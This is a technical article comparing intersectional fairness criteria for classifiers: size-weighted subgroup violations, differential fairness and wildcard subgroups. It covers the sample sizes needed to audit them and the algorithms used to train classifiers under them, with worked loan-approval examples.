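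In the Adult data, a group's weighted score tended to rise with its size, so small groups were unlikely to determine the overall result. Foulds and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to calculate how unequally each measure spreads its scores over the population. The coefficient was between 0.26 and 0.38 for the weighted measure and between 0.10 and 0.15 for differential fairness, their ratio-based criterion. They accept that the weighted measure can be defended on a utilitarian view that adds up everyone's welfare, since a small improvement for many people can then justify a loss for a few.

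### An early comparison of the two kinds of training

In experiments from 2019, Foulds and colleagues trained small neural networks with a penalty for unfairness, using either the size-weighted violation or the ε of differential fairness, and compared them with an ordinary network. The Adult task was to predict whether a person had a high income, with race, gender and nationality as protected attributes. The COMPAS task was to predict reoffending, with race and gender protected. The table gives results for the networks' yes/no decisions when both penalties aimed at perfect fairness:

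| Data and training | Accuracy | Size-weighted violation | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 83.9% | 0.040 | 2.115 |
| Adult, size-weighted penalty | 83.5% | 0.017 | 1.843 |
| Adult, ratio penalty | 81.1% | 0.003 | 1.602 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 70.0% | 0.062 | 0.897 |
| COMPAS, size-weighted penalty | 69.0% | 0.017 | 0.825 |
| COMPAS, ratio penalty | 68.6% | 0.015 | 0.207 |

On the Adult data, the ratio penalty did better on both measures of fairness, including the one that the size-weighted penalty was supposed to reduce. But the network trained with the ratio penalty lost 2.8 points of accuracy and the other lost only 0.4, so the two penalties probably differed in strength. A stronger size-weighted penalty might have closed part of the gap, which makes this result weaker evidence against weighting by size than it seems.

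The ratio penalty also did not come close to equal treatment. An ε of 1.602 means that one of the two decisions was still about five times as likely in one cell as in another. The paper's main figure for this network is much lower, at 0.428, because it uses predicted probabilities instead of decisions.

The COMPAS results support the objection better. The two networks trained with fairness penalties had similar accuracy and almost the same low size-weighted violation, but the largest ratio between cells was about 1.2 with the ratio penalty and 2.3 with the size-weighted penalty. The size-weighted penalty also failed to improve the scores of small groups, while the ratio penalty improved scores for groups of every size.

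### The statistical case for the weight

Kearns and colleagues chose the weight for a statistical reason. A workable criterion has to ignore groups that are too small to estimate and allow small deviations in the others, and the single parameter γ does both. Changing one decision in a group of ten moves the group's selection rate by ten percentage points. In a population of 1,000, the same change moves the size-weighted violation by at most 0.001, whatever the size of the group. This stability allows a sample of moderate size to give reliable scores for a very large class of groups.

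Lee and colleagues defend the weight with the example of a one-person group. If the population is split equally between two clusters, that group is as far from parity as possible whichever cluster the person is in. A bank that approves 44% of applicants has the same problem, because a one-person cell has a violation of at least 44 points and would determine the bank's result under an unweighted criterion.

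These arguments show that small groups need some allowance, but not that it should be inversely proportional to group size. The random error in a group's rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. A group of 10 therefore has about ten times the error of a group of 1,000, but the size weight allows it a hundred times the deviation.

### Other ways to handle small groups

Foulds and colleagues point out that one could drop the weight P(g) from the criterion of Kearns and colleagues, but the criterion would then lose its statistical guarantee. Only the plain tolerance ν would remain, and the wildcard patterns would again be redundant. Dropping the weight is reasonable with two or three attributes, where each cell may have plenty of people. Foulds and colleagues have such cases in mind, with 4 to 32 cells. With 18 attributes, most occupied cells would be too small to judge.

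With a **minimum size**, the cells that remain get the full protection of ν, but the cut-off is abrupt. If the minimum is 30, a cell of 29 people has no guarantee of its own, and its members are protected only as part of larger groups. Lowering the minimum doesn't necessarily help small cells. When Kim and colleagues varied it, large cells became fairer on new data at every setting and medium-sized cells did so when the minimum was low enough, but small cells showed no reliable improvement at any setting.

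Differential fairness compares cells by the ratio of their outcome rates and gives a small cell as much influence as a large one, but a few decisions can produce an extreme ratio. If a bank approves none of the ten people in one cell and half of those in another, the ratio is infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid infinite ratios by adding a small number α to the count of each outcome. With α = 1, the estimated rate for the ten people is 1/12 and the ratio is 6. With α = 0.1, the rate is 0.1/10.2 and the ratio is 51. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* warns that with many attributes the result depends mainly on α and is therefore uninformative.

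*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises the size weight for discounting small groups and the plain tolerance for treating a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. It counts a violation only when a statistical test rejects the hypothesis of equal rates, so the evidence required adjusts to the size of the group. At an approval rate of 50%, all ten members of a group would be refused by chance once in 1,024 cases, so a test would flag the bank that a size weight of γ = 0.005 lets through. In a group of four, all the members would be refused by chance once in 16 cases, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a group of a few people may never provide conclusive evidence, however large the disparity.

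### Why patterns use only "and"

A wildcard pattern joins its conditions with "and", so it can't describe the reviewer's example of women who are over 50 or under 20. Yang and colleagues replied that they had only picked the most common cases and that users could add such groups.

When violations are unweighted and every cell is checked, the reviewer's group, women over 50 or under 20, does not need a separate test. But if violations are weighted by group size, this group's violation can exceed γ even when every wildcard subgroup is within the limit. Suppose the data have three age bands. The group's surplus is the surplus of all women minus the surplus of women in the middle band. If those two surpluses are both at the limit but have opposite signs, the group's violation is 2γ.

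Some "or" groups add no further constraint, even when violations are weighted by group size. Kearns and colleagues assume that whenever a group is in the class, so is its complement, the group of everyone outside it. The complement of "men aged 60 or under" is "women or anyone over 60". These two groups have the same size-weighted violation, so limiting it for one also limits it for the other.

Kim and colleagues allow any union of cells as a group and let the user choose which groups to list. They compare the predictions for each listed group with those for everyone outside it. In their experiments, however, they list only one-attribute groups, two-attribute groups and sufficiently large cells, all of which are "and" groups.

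The choice of list can matter a lot under size weights. The next table compares the largest size-weighted violation in each family for three classifiers. The first is the four-cell example above, the second is the classifier that approves only Black men and white women, and the third approves people whose string of ten independent, evenly split attributes contains an even number of 1s.

| Classifier | Cells | Wildcard subgroups | All unions of cells | Largest unweighted violation, any family |
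|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only Black men and white women | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Even number of 1s, ten attributes | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last classifier decides entirely by protected attributes, approving everyone in 512 cells and refusing everyone in the other 512. Each cell is so small that its weighted score is negligible, and every larger wildcard subgroup has a rate of exactly 50%. The classifier would therefore satisfy the size-weighted wildcard criterion at γ = 0.0005. Checking wildcard subgroups catches disparities that accumulate along an attribute or combination of attributes, but it can miss those that alternate from cell to cell.

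Adding every union would catch this classifier but would require a lot of data. The union with the largest score contains every cell with a positive surplus, including those whose surplus is positive by chance, so the errors of many small cells add up. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* describes the corresponding trade-off for distances between the approved and refused populations. The maximum over "and" groups lies between the maximum over cells and the total variation distance, which is the maximum over all unions. The data needed to estimate the maximum over "and" groups grow linearly with the number of attributes, while the data needed for total variation grow exponentially.

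*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* gives two further reasons for using "and". A search over such groups returns one clearly described group instead of a mixture of several partial ones, so somebody could design a remedy for it. A shorter list of groups also restricts the classifier less, so it can be more accurate. The weighted-sum groups that Kearns and colleagues used in their experiments form a wider class that includes all the "and" groups and others such as "at least two of: woman, Black, over 60". This class still excludes the pair "Black men and white women", because no weighted sum separates those two cells from the other two.

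### Averages can hide a group

All the criteria so far limit the largest violation. The same reviewer worried that Yang and colleagues were using an average instead. Someone who wanted to discriminate against one group could then lower the average by adding many subsets of the remaining population to the list.

For the bank that refused the ten applicants, the violations are 50 points for their cell, 5.6 for each of two others, 0.6 for the largest cell and zero for the other five wildcard subgroups. The average over the nine groups is 6.9 points. Suppose the bank now adds 91 groups drawn from the largest cell, each also with a violation of 0.6 points. The average over the 100 groups falls to 1.2 points, although no decision has changed. The maximum is still 50 points, because adding groups cannot lower it.

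Weighting the average by size prevents this kind of manipulation but hides the ten applicants in another way. The four cells' size-weighted violations add up to the average violation per person. Each cell has a surplus or shortfall of five approvals, so the sum is 20/1,000, or two percentage points.

Yang and colleagues replied that they do limit each group's violation separately. The word "average" came from their training procedure, which minimises the classifier's error plus a weighted sum of the violations. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights and combines the resulting classifiers into one that meets the limit for every group.

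*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, from November 2026, still averages across groups, but it counts only the part of each group's disparity that sampling error can't explain. This excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the disparity's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The overall score is the mean excess across all groups. If one of 1,000 groups has an excess of 30 percentage points and the others have none, the score is 0.03 percentage points. A disparity in a very small group may not count at all, because its interval is likely to contain zero.

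## Checking each criterion on a finite sample

An auditor rarely sees every decision a classifier will make, and so estimates each group's rates from a sample. These estimates differ from the true rates by chance. The size of the error depends mainly on how many people from the group are in the sample, so the three criteria need very different amounts of data.

### Ten thousand people and ten attributes

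Suppose an auditor has 10,000 decisions about people with ten independent binary attributes, and half the population has each value. The classifier is fair and approves half of every cell. For a group of n people with true approval rate r, the standard error of the observed rate (its typical chance deviation) is √(r(1 − r)/n).

| Order | Groups | Average people per group | Standard error of a 50% rate |
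|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent groups) | 20 | 5,000 | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 180 | 2,500 | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 3,360 | 625 | 2.0 points |
| 7 | 15,360 | 78 | 5.7 points |
| 10 (cells) | 1,024 | 10 | 16.0 points |

The number of people per cell also varies by chance. On average, about 15 of the 1,024 cells would have an observed rate of exactly 0% or 100%. The largest violation in the sample would therefore almost certainly be about 50 points, although the true violation is zero everywhere.

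An auditor needs 625 people per group to get a standard error of 2 percentage points. The auditor can check the independent groups with 1,250 people, however many attributes there are, but checking the cells takes 640,000 people with ten attributes and 164 million with 18.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the auditor tests each of the 59,049 wildcard subgroups at the 5% level, a fair classifier will trigger about 2,950 false alarms on average, compared with 51 for the cells and one for the independent groups. The subgroups overlap, so the alarms come in clusters, but the overlap doesn't change the expected number. Exact tests produce somewhat fewer, because in a group of ten no cut-off has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, so the test has to use one with a lower rate.

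The usual correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting a given violation then takes about six times as many people, because the observed rate has to be 4.9 standard errors from the expected one instead of 2. A one-sided test also can't flag any group of 20 or fewer people, even if the classifier refuses all of them.

Small groups are hard to judge even one at a time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates how many members of a group of ten must be refused to show, at the 5% level, that the group is at a disadvantage. It takes six refusals if the classifier refuses 30% of the population, eight if it refuses 40% and nine if it refuses half. If the classifier refuses 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, to show a disadvantage.

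### How full the cells are in real data

Real attributes are neither independent nor evenly split, so some cells are much smaller than average and others are empty. Kim and colleagues tabulate this for four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Possible cells | Occupied cells | Occupied cells with at most 1% of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
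| CivilComments | 3,365 | 3 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | 262,144 | 1,180 | 1,175 |

In Communities and Crime, fewer than 1 in 200 possible cells contain any records. The 1,994 records can fill at most 1,994 cells, and several attributes measure nearly the same thing, such as the share of immigrants who arrived within the last five, eight or ten years. The totals imply that at least 456 cells contain a single community, so the observed rate in each of these cells is either 0% or 100%.

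Adult looks much easier when the attributes are coded coarsely. Kim and colleagues make all four binary, and their smallest cell has 192 people, which gives a 50% rate a standard error of 3.6 points. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, divide the Adult records more finely by race. Their smallest group has 9,216 people when they divide by gender alone, 963 when they add nationality and 5 when they also add race. The median group size falls from 14,719 to 5,195 and then to 172.

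### Why the smallest group determines the error

Statisticians use generalization bounds to limit how far results on a sample can be from the truth. The simplest one here uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For one group of n_g people and a fixed classifier, the observed rate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n_g))

of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. To cover a whole list of G groups at once, the auditor gives each group an equal share of the allowed failure probability, δ/G. The limit becomes

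√(ln(2G/δ) / (2n_g))

The smallest group has the largest error, so its size determines the guarantee for the list. The number of groups appears only inside the logarithm. With δ = 0.05 and every cell at its average size, the sample of 10,000 gives:

| Family | Groups | Smallest group | Logarithmic term | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | 20 | 5,000 | 6.7 | 2.6 points |
| Cells | 1,024 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 74 points |
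| Wildcard subgroups | 59,049 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 87 points |

Going from 20 groups to 59,049 multiplies the bound by 1.5. Going from 5,000 people to about ten multiplies it by 23.

The logarithm is probably necessary. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that a factor of √(log G) is unavoidable in a related problem, where a learner tries to match the best available accuracy in every group. The proof uses only two candidate classifiers and two groups for each binary coordinate.

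The number of cells still has a large effect on the total sample needed, because each new binary attribute halves the average number of people per cell. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove a lower bound in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*. Any test that uses a random sample to reliably distinguish a classifier with no violation from one with a violation of at least ε in some cell needs on the order of G/ε² people, where G is the number of cells.

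A trained classifier adds another source of error, because the training algorithm picked it using the same data. The bound must then hold for every classifier the algorithm could have picked, which adds a term for the flexibility of that set. Kim and colleagues prove such a bound, which depends on the size of the smallest group on the list (or the smallest complement of a group) and on the logarithm of the number of groups.

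### What the size weight changes

The size-weighted violation avoids the problem of the smallest group. Multiplying out its definition gives

P(g) × |r(g) − r| = |P(h = 1 and g) − P(g) × P(h = 1)|

Every probability on the right is a share of the whole population, so the auditor can estimate it from all 10,000 people. If we treat the overall rate as known, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimates of all 59,049 size-weighted violations within 0.027 of their true values.

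Kearns and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers infinite classes of groups. It replaces the logarithm of the number of groups with the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how finely a class of groups can divide people. A class "shatters" a set of people if, for every selection from the set, some group in the class contains the selected people and no others from the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

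The VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its number of groups, because a set of d people has 2^d possible selections and each needs its own group. For wildcard patterns, this bound is log₂(3^M), or about 1.585M. Their VC dimension is also at least M, because they can make every possible selection from M people who each have a 0 for a different attribute and a 1 for all the others. The pattern for a given selection has a 1 at the attribute where each excluded person has a 0, and an asterisk everywhere else.

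The cells have a VC dimension of 1, because no cell contains two people with different attributes and no cell contains just one of two people with the same attributes. The class of all unions of cells can shatter a set with one person from every cell, so its VC dimension is 2^M. For ten attributes, that is 1,024, compared with at most 15 for the wildcard subgroups.

With a sample of m people, the bound of Kearns and colleagues limits the error to roughly

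√((VC(H) + VC(𝒢)) × log m / m)

apart from constants, further logarithmic factors and a term for the failure probability. Here 𝒢 is the class of groups and H is the set of classifiers the algorithm could have chosen. An auditor checking one fixed classifier doesn't need the term for H. The sample therefore has to grow only about linearly with the number of attributes, although the number of groups grows exponentially. Kearns and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is computation, since finding the worst group is hard even with enough data.

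But this accuracy is in size-weighted units. When the overall rate is 50%, an average cell in the sample of 10,000 can have a size-weighted violation of at most about 0.0005, and the margin of error is over 50 times that. Recovering the cell's own rate requires dividing by its share of the population, which magnifies the error, so the estimate is again limited by how few people were sampled from the cell. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) finds the same for error rates. After the division, the denominator of its bound is n × P(g), the expected number of group members in the sample.

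### An unproved conjecture about the group counts

Yang and colleagues prove two bounds for their unweighted criteria, and both depend on the smallest group. A longer list of groups also loosens the bound for their faster "plug-in" method, which contains the logarithm of the number of groups, a factor for the number of constraints, and a sum over all groups of terms proportional to 1/P(g). With ten evenly split attributes, the sum of 1/P(g) is 40 for the independent groups, about 1 million for the cells and 9.8 million for the wildcard subgroups.

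The bound is therefore worse for the wildcard subgroups than for the cells, although the two criteria are equivalent. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the true dependence is on the number of groups on the list or the number of cells, whichever is smaller, but they left the details to future work.

The averaging argument supports the conjecture for the full wildcard family. Suppose every wildcard subgroup has an observed violation of at most ν. The cells are wildcard subgroups, so if sampling adds at most e to a cell's violation, every cell's true violation is at most ν + e, and so is every larger subgroup's. The auditor therefore needs a bound only for the 2^M cells, which lowers the figure in the table from 87 points to 74. This assumes that the sample includes members of every cell in the population.

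The argument doesn't help when the list leaves out the cells. For example, three binary attributes give 18 groups of orders 1 and 2 but only eight cells. Working with the cells makes the logarithm slightly smaller but halves the size of the smallest group, so the bound gets worse. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Monteiro Paes and colleagues settle the conjecture for such lists, so it appears to remain open.

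### Parity that does not carry over

Suppose a training algorithm gives a cell of ten people a selection rate of 50%. The true rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Equalising the observed rates of small cells may therefore do little to equalise the rates among future applicants.

Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing an ordinary classifier with fair classifiers trained using different minimum group sizes. For each cell, they measured how much the fair classifier reduced the disparity on test data, and they sorted the cells into three bands by size. The small cells showed no reliable improvement at any minimum group size, and their reductions were scattered widely around or below zero.

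Small cells also have few members in the test data, so measurement noise probably accounts for part of this scatter. The experiment can't separate this noise from a real failure to improve.

### Choosing a minimum size

The most direct remedy is to judge only groups above some minimum size. In the example with 10,000 people, an auditor who tests the 200 groups of orders 1 and 2 can estimate every rate to within 3.7 points after correcting for multiple testing. Adding the 960 groups of order 3 widens the margin to 5.8 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would make sense to stop at pairs of attributes.

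Kim and colleagues set the minimum cell size as a share of the records, which they chose by comparing accuracy and fairness on validation data. They chose 1% for Adult and CivilComments, 20% for the Dutch census and 0.1% for Communities and Crime. In Communities and Crime, 0.1% of the 1,994 communities is about two, so the minimum excludes little more than the single-community cells. Their fairness score weights cells by size, so errors in tiny cells hardly affect it, and the low minimum is not evidence that cells of two or three communities are large enough to judge.

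Monteiro Paes and colleagues relax the criterion in another way. They use conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, to average the violations over the worst-treated share of groups instead of taking the single worst one. The number of people needed to test this grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. If the auditor can choose which groups to sample and can find two people from any of them, the number needed doesn't depend on the number of groups. But it grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 160,000 at ε = 0.05, before any constant factor. The relaxation can also hide a single badly treated cell. If the auditor averages over the worst 5% of 1,024 equally weighted cells, one cell with a violation of 50 points adds only about one point to the result.

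### Borrowing information from similar groups

A statistical model can estimate a small cell's rate using data from related groups. Foulds and colleagues train a model to predict the classifier's decision from the protected attributes alone, then calculate the fairness measure from the model's predictions. The model's estimate for Black women, for example, can use the decisions about all women and all Black people.

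Their simplest version is the smoothing described earlier, which adds a small number α to the count of each outcome. A more elaborate version, hierarchical logistic regression, works in three steps:

1. A logistic regression gives each attribute value its own effect and adds the effects up to predict the log-odds of approval for every cell.
2. Each cell's own log-odds can differ from this prediction by a random amount, whose typical size the model learns from the data.
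3. The model combines the prediction with the cell's records. A cell with many records ends up close to its observed rate, and a cell with few stays close to the prediction.

Because the model is Bayesian, it produces a distribution of plausible values for the fairness measure, so the auditor can report an estimate and its uncertainty.

Foulds and colleagues tested how well such models predict outcomes for each cell in new data, using the average log-likelihood as the score (higher is better). On the full Adult training set, the raw rates scored −0.437 and the hierarchical model −0.432. With a tenth of the data, the scores were −0.458 and −0.438, so the model helped more when records were scarce. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the hierarchical model's advantage was small with both amounts of data.

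This approach can miss fairness gerrymandering, which consists of interactions between attributes, if its regression only adds up their separate effects. For the classifier that approves only Black men and white women, such a regression would predict a rate of 50% in every cell. The hierarchical model can correct this if the cells have enough records, but in a small cell it would pull the estimate towards the average and understate real discrimination.

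*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses a Bayesian method without borrowing information between groups. It counts approvals and refusals inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it starts from a prior that favours no outcome, simulates plausible values of the difference in rates, and reports a violation if the middle 95% of these values excludes zero. This gives a small group a wide interval instead of a misleadingly precise rate.

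### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

Němeček and colleagues propose a measure, the maximum subgroup discrepancy, that needs relatively little data even with many attributes. It is the largest difference, across all wildcard subgroups, between a subgroup's share of the approved applicants and its share of the refused ones. As explained earlier, this difference is the subgroup's size-weighted violation divided by r(1 − r), so the worst group is the same under both measures.

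Suppose the auditor has at least N approved and N refused applicants. Němeček and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true discrepancy exceeds the observed one by at most

4 × √((2M + ln(2/δ)) / (2N))

The proof applies a concentration bound to all 3^M patterns at once, separately for approved and refused applicants, and adds the two errors. The term 2M comes from rounding up ln(3^M), which is about 1.1M.

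For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 78,000 applicants of each kind with 10 attributes, and 129,000 with 18. Going from 10 to 18 attributes multiplies the number of cells by 256 but increases the required sample by only two thirds. The formula's constants are also larger than necessary. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly, without the rounding, reduces the requirements to about 12,300 and 19,300.

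Finding the worst wildcard subgroup is still a hard search problem. Němeček and colleagues solve it with mixed-integer optimization, which can find the maximum without checking every pattern. The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) implements the measure and can also test a particular subgroup against a tolerance.

The measure needs less data because it discounts small groups, as the size weight does. The ten refused applicants from the earlier loan example have a discrepancy of only 0.02, which a sample with a margin of 0.05 could not reliably reveal. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 25 times as many people, or over 300,000 of each kind even with the sharper constants.

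### Who bears the burden of proof

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that scarce data is a moral problem as well as a statistical one. Disadvantaged groups are often under-represented in data, so a group can be small in the records but large in the population. A measure that relaxes its standard for small groups may then relax it for the people it is supposed to protect. Under their requirement of "minimal justice", the standard must be no lower for such groups. This objection applies to measures that weight groups by size.

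They also require a measure to create sensible incentives. Suppose a classifier is 15% accurate for a minority and 85% accurate overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the size-weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the auditor collects more records until the minority makes up 20%, with the same accuracies, the gap rises to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). The classifier looks less fair only because the auditor gathered more evidence. An auditor could avoid this by weighting the gap by the group's known share of the population instead of its share of the sample.

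Their final requirement is that a measure apply one idea of fairness consistently, without exempting some small number of people. They propose to meet all three requirements by combining the minimum accuracy c with a hypothesis test to handle the uncertainty. An "optimist" running this test presumes that the classifier is fair and rejects this only if some group's accuracy is clearly below c, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and accepts it as fair only if every group's accuracy is clearly above c.

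For a group of n people with observed accuracy m, the optimist and the pessimist both use the interval m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n). Suppose c is 70%. With 1,000 people and an accuracy of 67%, the upper end is 69.4%, so even the optimist rejects the classifier. With ten people and an accuracy of 50%, the interval runs from 24% to 76%, so the optimist accepts the classifier and the pessimist doesn't. Accepting it leaves the ten people with the risk of an undetected failure, while rejecting it makes the classifier's owner find more evidence. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's test may suit uses where the ethical risks are greater.

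A classifier may also pass the optimist's test only because there are too few records to prove anything. To see whether this happens in practice, Himmelreich and colleagues trained classifiers on growing shares of standard fairness datasets. Both tests generally certified higher levels of accuracy as the data grew, so collecting more data usually helped. A few of the critical groups had only one or two members, and their results were erratic.

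The formula itself fails for groups that small. If a group has one member and the classifier is right about that person, m is 1 and the interval has no width, so the pessimist certifies perfect accuracy for the group. An exact binomial calculation would put the lower limit at 5%. With exact limits, a group needs at least nine people, all classified correctly, to be certified at 70% accuracy. A pessimist auditing the 2,592 European subgroups that Himmelreich and colleagues count would therefore need at least 23,328 people, nine in each subgroup, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

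## Training classifiers under each criterion

To train a fair classifier, a bank has to find the most accurate rule that satisfies its criterion. For demographic parity with a tolerance of ν, the problem is to

minimise error(h), subject to r(g) − r ≤ ν and r − r(g) ≤ ν for every group g on the list

The three criteria differ only in which groups they constrain. With ten binary attributes, there are 40 constraints for the independent groups, 2,048 for the intersectional cells and 118,098 for the wildcard subgroups. If every group has the same tolerance, the constraints on the cells imply the other wildcard constraints, so a bank needs the full wildcard set only if it weights violations by group size or drops small cells.

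### Penalty weights and the GroupFair loop

GroupFair, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, gives each constraint a penalty weight and adds the weighted violations to the error:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σ_g [λ_g⁺ (r(g) − r − ν) + λ_g⁻ (r − r(g) − ν)]

Here λ_g⁺ is the price of approving too many members of g, and λ_g⁻ is the price of approving too few. The algorithm then runs a loop:

1. Start with any weights, such as zero for every constraint.
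2. Find the classifier that minimises L for the current weights.
3. Measure how far that classifier is from each group's limits.
4. Raise the weight of each constraint that it breaks and lower the weight of each constraint with room to spare, keeping all weights between zero and a cap B.
5. Repeat for T rounds, then average the T classifiers.

To average the T classifiers, the bank picks one of them at random for each applicant. Averaging is necessary because the classifiers tend to overshoot. If the early ones approve too few women, the weight on that constraint rises until a later one approves too many, and then the weight falls again. There may be no single classifier within the tolerance, even though their average is. The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different decisions.

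The cap also loosens the guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove, which lets the average exceed the tolerance by about 1/B, plus terms for sampling error and for stopping the loop early. They used B = 50, so the 1/B term allows an excess of about two percentage points.

Step 2 has two versions. The weighted version trains a new classifier in every round, with separate penalties for approving and refusing each example. The penalty for approving a woman is lower when women have too few approvals. This version becomes the earlier algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues when the groups don't overlap and the weights are updated with a different formula. The plug-in version trains one model before the loop to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, then recalculates only the approval cut-offs in each round.

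### A cut-off for every cell

Let η be an applicant's probability of repaying. Approving the applicant has an expected error of 1 − η, and refusing has an expected error of η. An approval also raises the selection rate of every group the applicant belongs to, and it raises a small group's rate by more. Writing λ_g for λ_g⁺ − λ_g⁻ and p_g for the group's share of the population, the classifier that minimises L approves an applicant in cell a when

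η > ½ + ½ Σ_g λ_g × (1[a in g]/p_g − 1)

where 1[a in g] is 1 if the cell is part of the group and 0 otherwise. Everything on the right depends only on the applicant's cell.

Suppose 40% of applicants are women and 25% are over 60, and both groups have too few approvals. The bank constrains only the independent groups. The weights on "too few" are 0.1 for women and 0.06 for people over 60, and all the others are zero. The cut-offs are:

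| | Over 60 | 60 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 33.5% | 45.5% |
| Men | 46% | 58% |

When fairness constraints treat the groups independently, each protected attribute shifts the cut-off by a separate amount, so M numbers determine all 2^M cut-offs. Women over 60, for example, have their own cut-off even though no constraint is specific to them. Constraints on the intersectional cells allow a different shift for every cell.

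Yang and colleagues prove that some optimal classifier has this cell-by-cell form for any list of groups based on the protected attributes. The error and the group rates are averages of results in the cells, so choosing a classifier amounts to choosing one confusion matrix per cell. Choosing at random between two cut-off rules can produce any confusion matrix possible in a cell. An optimal classifier therefore needs at most two cut-off rules per cell and a probability of using each. The proof assumes that η varies continuously, with no large set of applicants sharing the same value.

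To apply such a rule, the bank has to know each applicant's protected attributes when it makes the decision. That may be impossible or illegal. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* gives the example of insurance in the European Union, where the law forbids using gender to set a price.

### Using the attributes only in training

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) derive the optimal rule both for a bank that can use the attributes and for one that can't. They enforce intersectional fairness and extend the results to independent groups. When the attributes are unavailable, the probability that the applicant belongs to a group, given the other features, replaces actual membership. With only the weight for women in the example above, a bank that can use sex would set cut-offs of 42.5% for women and 55% for men. A bank that can't would give an applicant with a 70% chance of being a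 woman, based on their record, a cut-off of 0.7 × 42.5% + 0.3 × 55% = 46.25%. A man with the same record would get the same cut-off, so the help is less precisely targeted at women, and the bank would have to adjust the weights to reach the same tolerance.

The tolerance can be a difference or a ratio. With a ratio of 0.8, every cell's approval rate and refusal rate must be at least 80% of the population's. If the bank approves 45% of applicants overall, each cell's approval rate must lie between 36% and 56%. Yang, Huang and Chang propose one algorithm that applies the constraint during training and another that adjusts a finished model, and report that both compare favourably with existing methods.

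*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* also enforces the intersectional criterion, but with a penalty instead of constraints. The penalty uses distance covariance, a measure of dependence that compares the distance between two people's predictions with the distance between their protected attributes, for every pair of people. Distance covariance is zero only if the predictions are statistically independent of the attributes. One version joins all the attributes into a single vector, so a penalty of zero means parity for every cell and therefore for every wildcard subgroup. Another version measures joint dependence differently but needs stronger assumptions when the attributes depend on one another.

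This approach can treat age as a number without having to divide it into bands. Its computation grows with the square of the number of records, while that of an earlier method that also handles mixed types of attribute grows with the cube. At 10,000 records, the earlier method needs 10,000 times as much computation, ignoring constant factors.

In the COMPAS reoffending data, a penalty on only "Caucasian" versus "non-Caucasian" brought those two groups' average predictions closer together but left disparities between genders and among the ethnic groups within "non-Caucasian". Penalising dependence on gender and detailed ethnicity together produced similar average predictions for every combination of gender and ethnicity. The user sets the strength of the penalty, not the maximum disparity, so someone still has to measure the remaining disparities and decide whether they are small enough.

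### Searching for the worst group

GroupFair measures every group on its list in every round. With 18 binary attributes, the list could contain 387 million wildcard subgroups. Kearns and colleagues avoid the list by treating training as a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner chooses a classifier with low error and low penalties. The auditor looks for the group with the largest size-weighted violation and puts the whole available penalty, C, on that group. If every group is within the limit γ, the auditor imposes no penalty. The average of the learner's choices approaches the most accurate classifier that satisfies the criterion. That classifier may again be a random mixture.

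Both players solve the same kind of problem. The learner sorts people into "approve" and "refuse", and the auditor sorts them into "in the group" and "outside it", with a cost for each choice. Kearns and colleagues therefore assume access to a good method for classification with costs, and give two algorithms that use it:

- In one, the learner adds random noise to the costs before choosing. This algorithm provably converges in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the data. But the formula, 4√n × ln(2/δ)/e⁴ for n records, failure probability δ and accuracy e, gives about 105 million rounds for 1,994 records when δ and e are both 0.05.
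- In the other, called fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. The proof guarantees convergence only in the limit, but each round is much cheaper, so they used this algorithm in their experiments.

The auditor's search is hard because it is a learning problem. Suppose a bank approves half of its applicants, and 40% of applicants are women, who are approved at a rate of 35%. Their size-weighted violation is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The approval rate for men must be 60%, so guessing "refused" for every woman and "approved" for every man is right 62% of the time. In general, when half of the applicants are approved, a group with a size-weighted violation of v allows guesses that are right with probability ½ + 2v, so finding the worst group is the same as finding the group whose membership best predicts the decisions.

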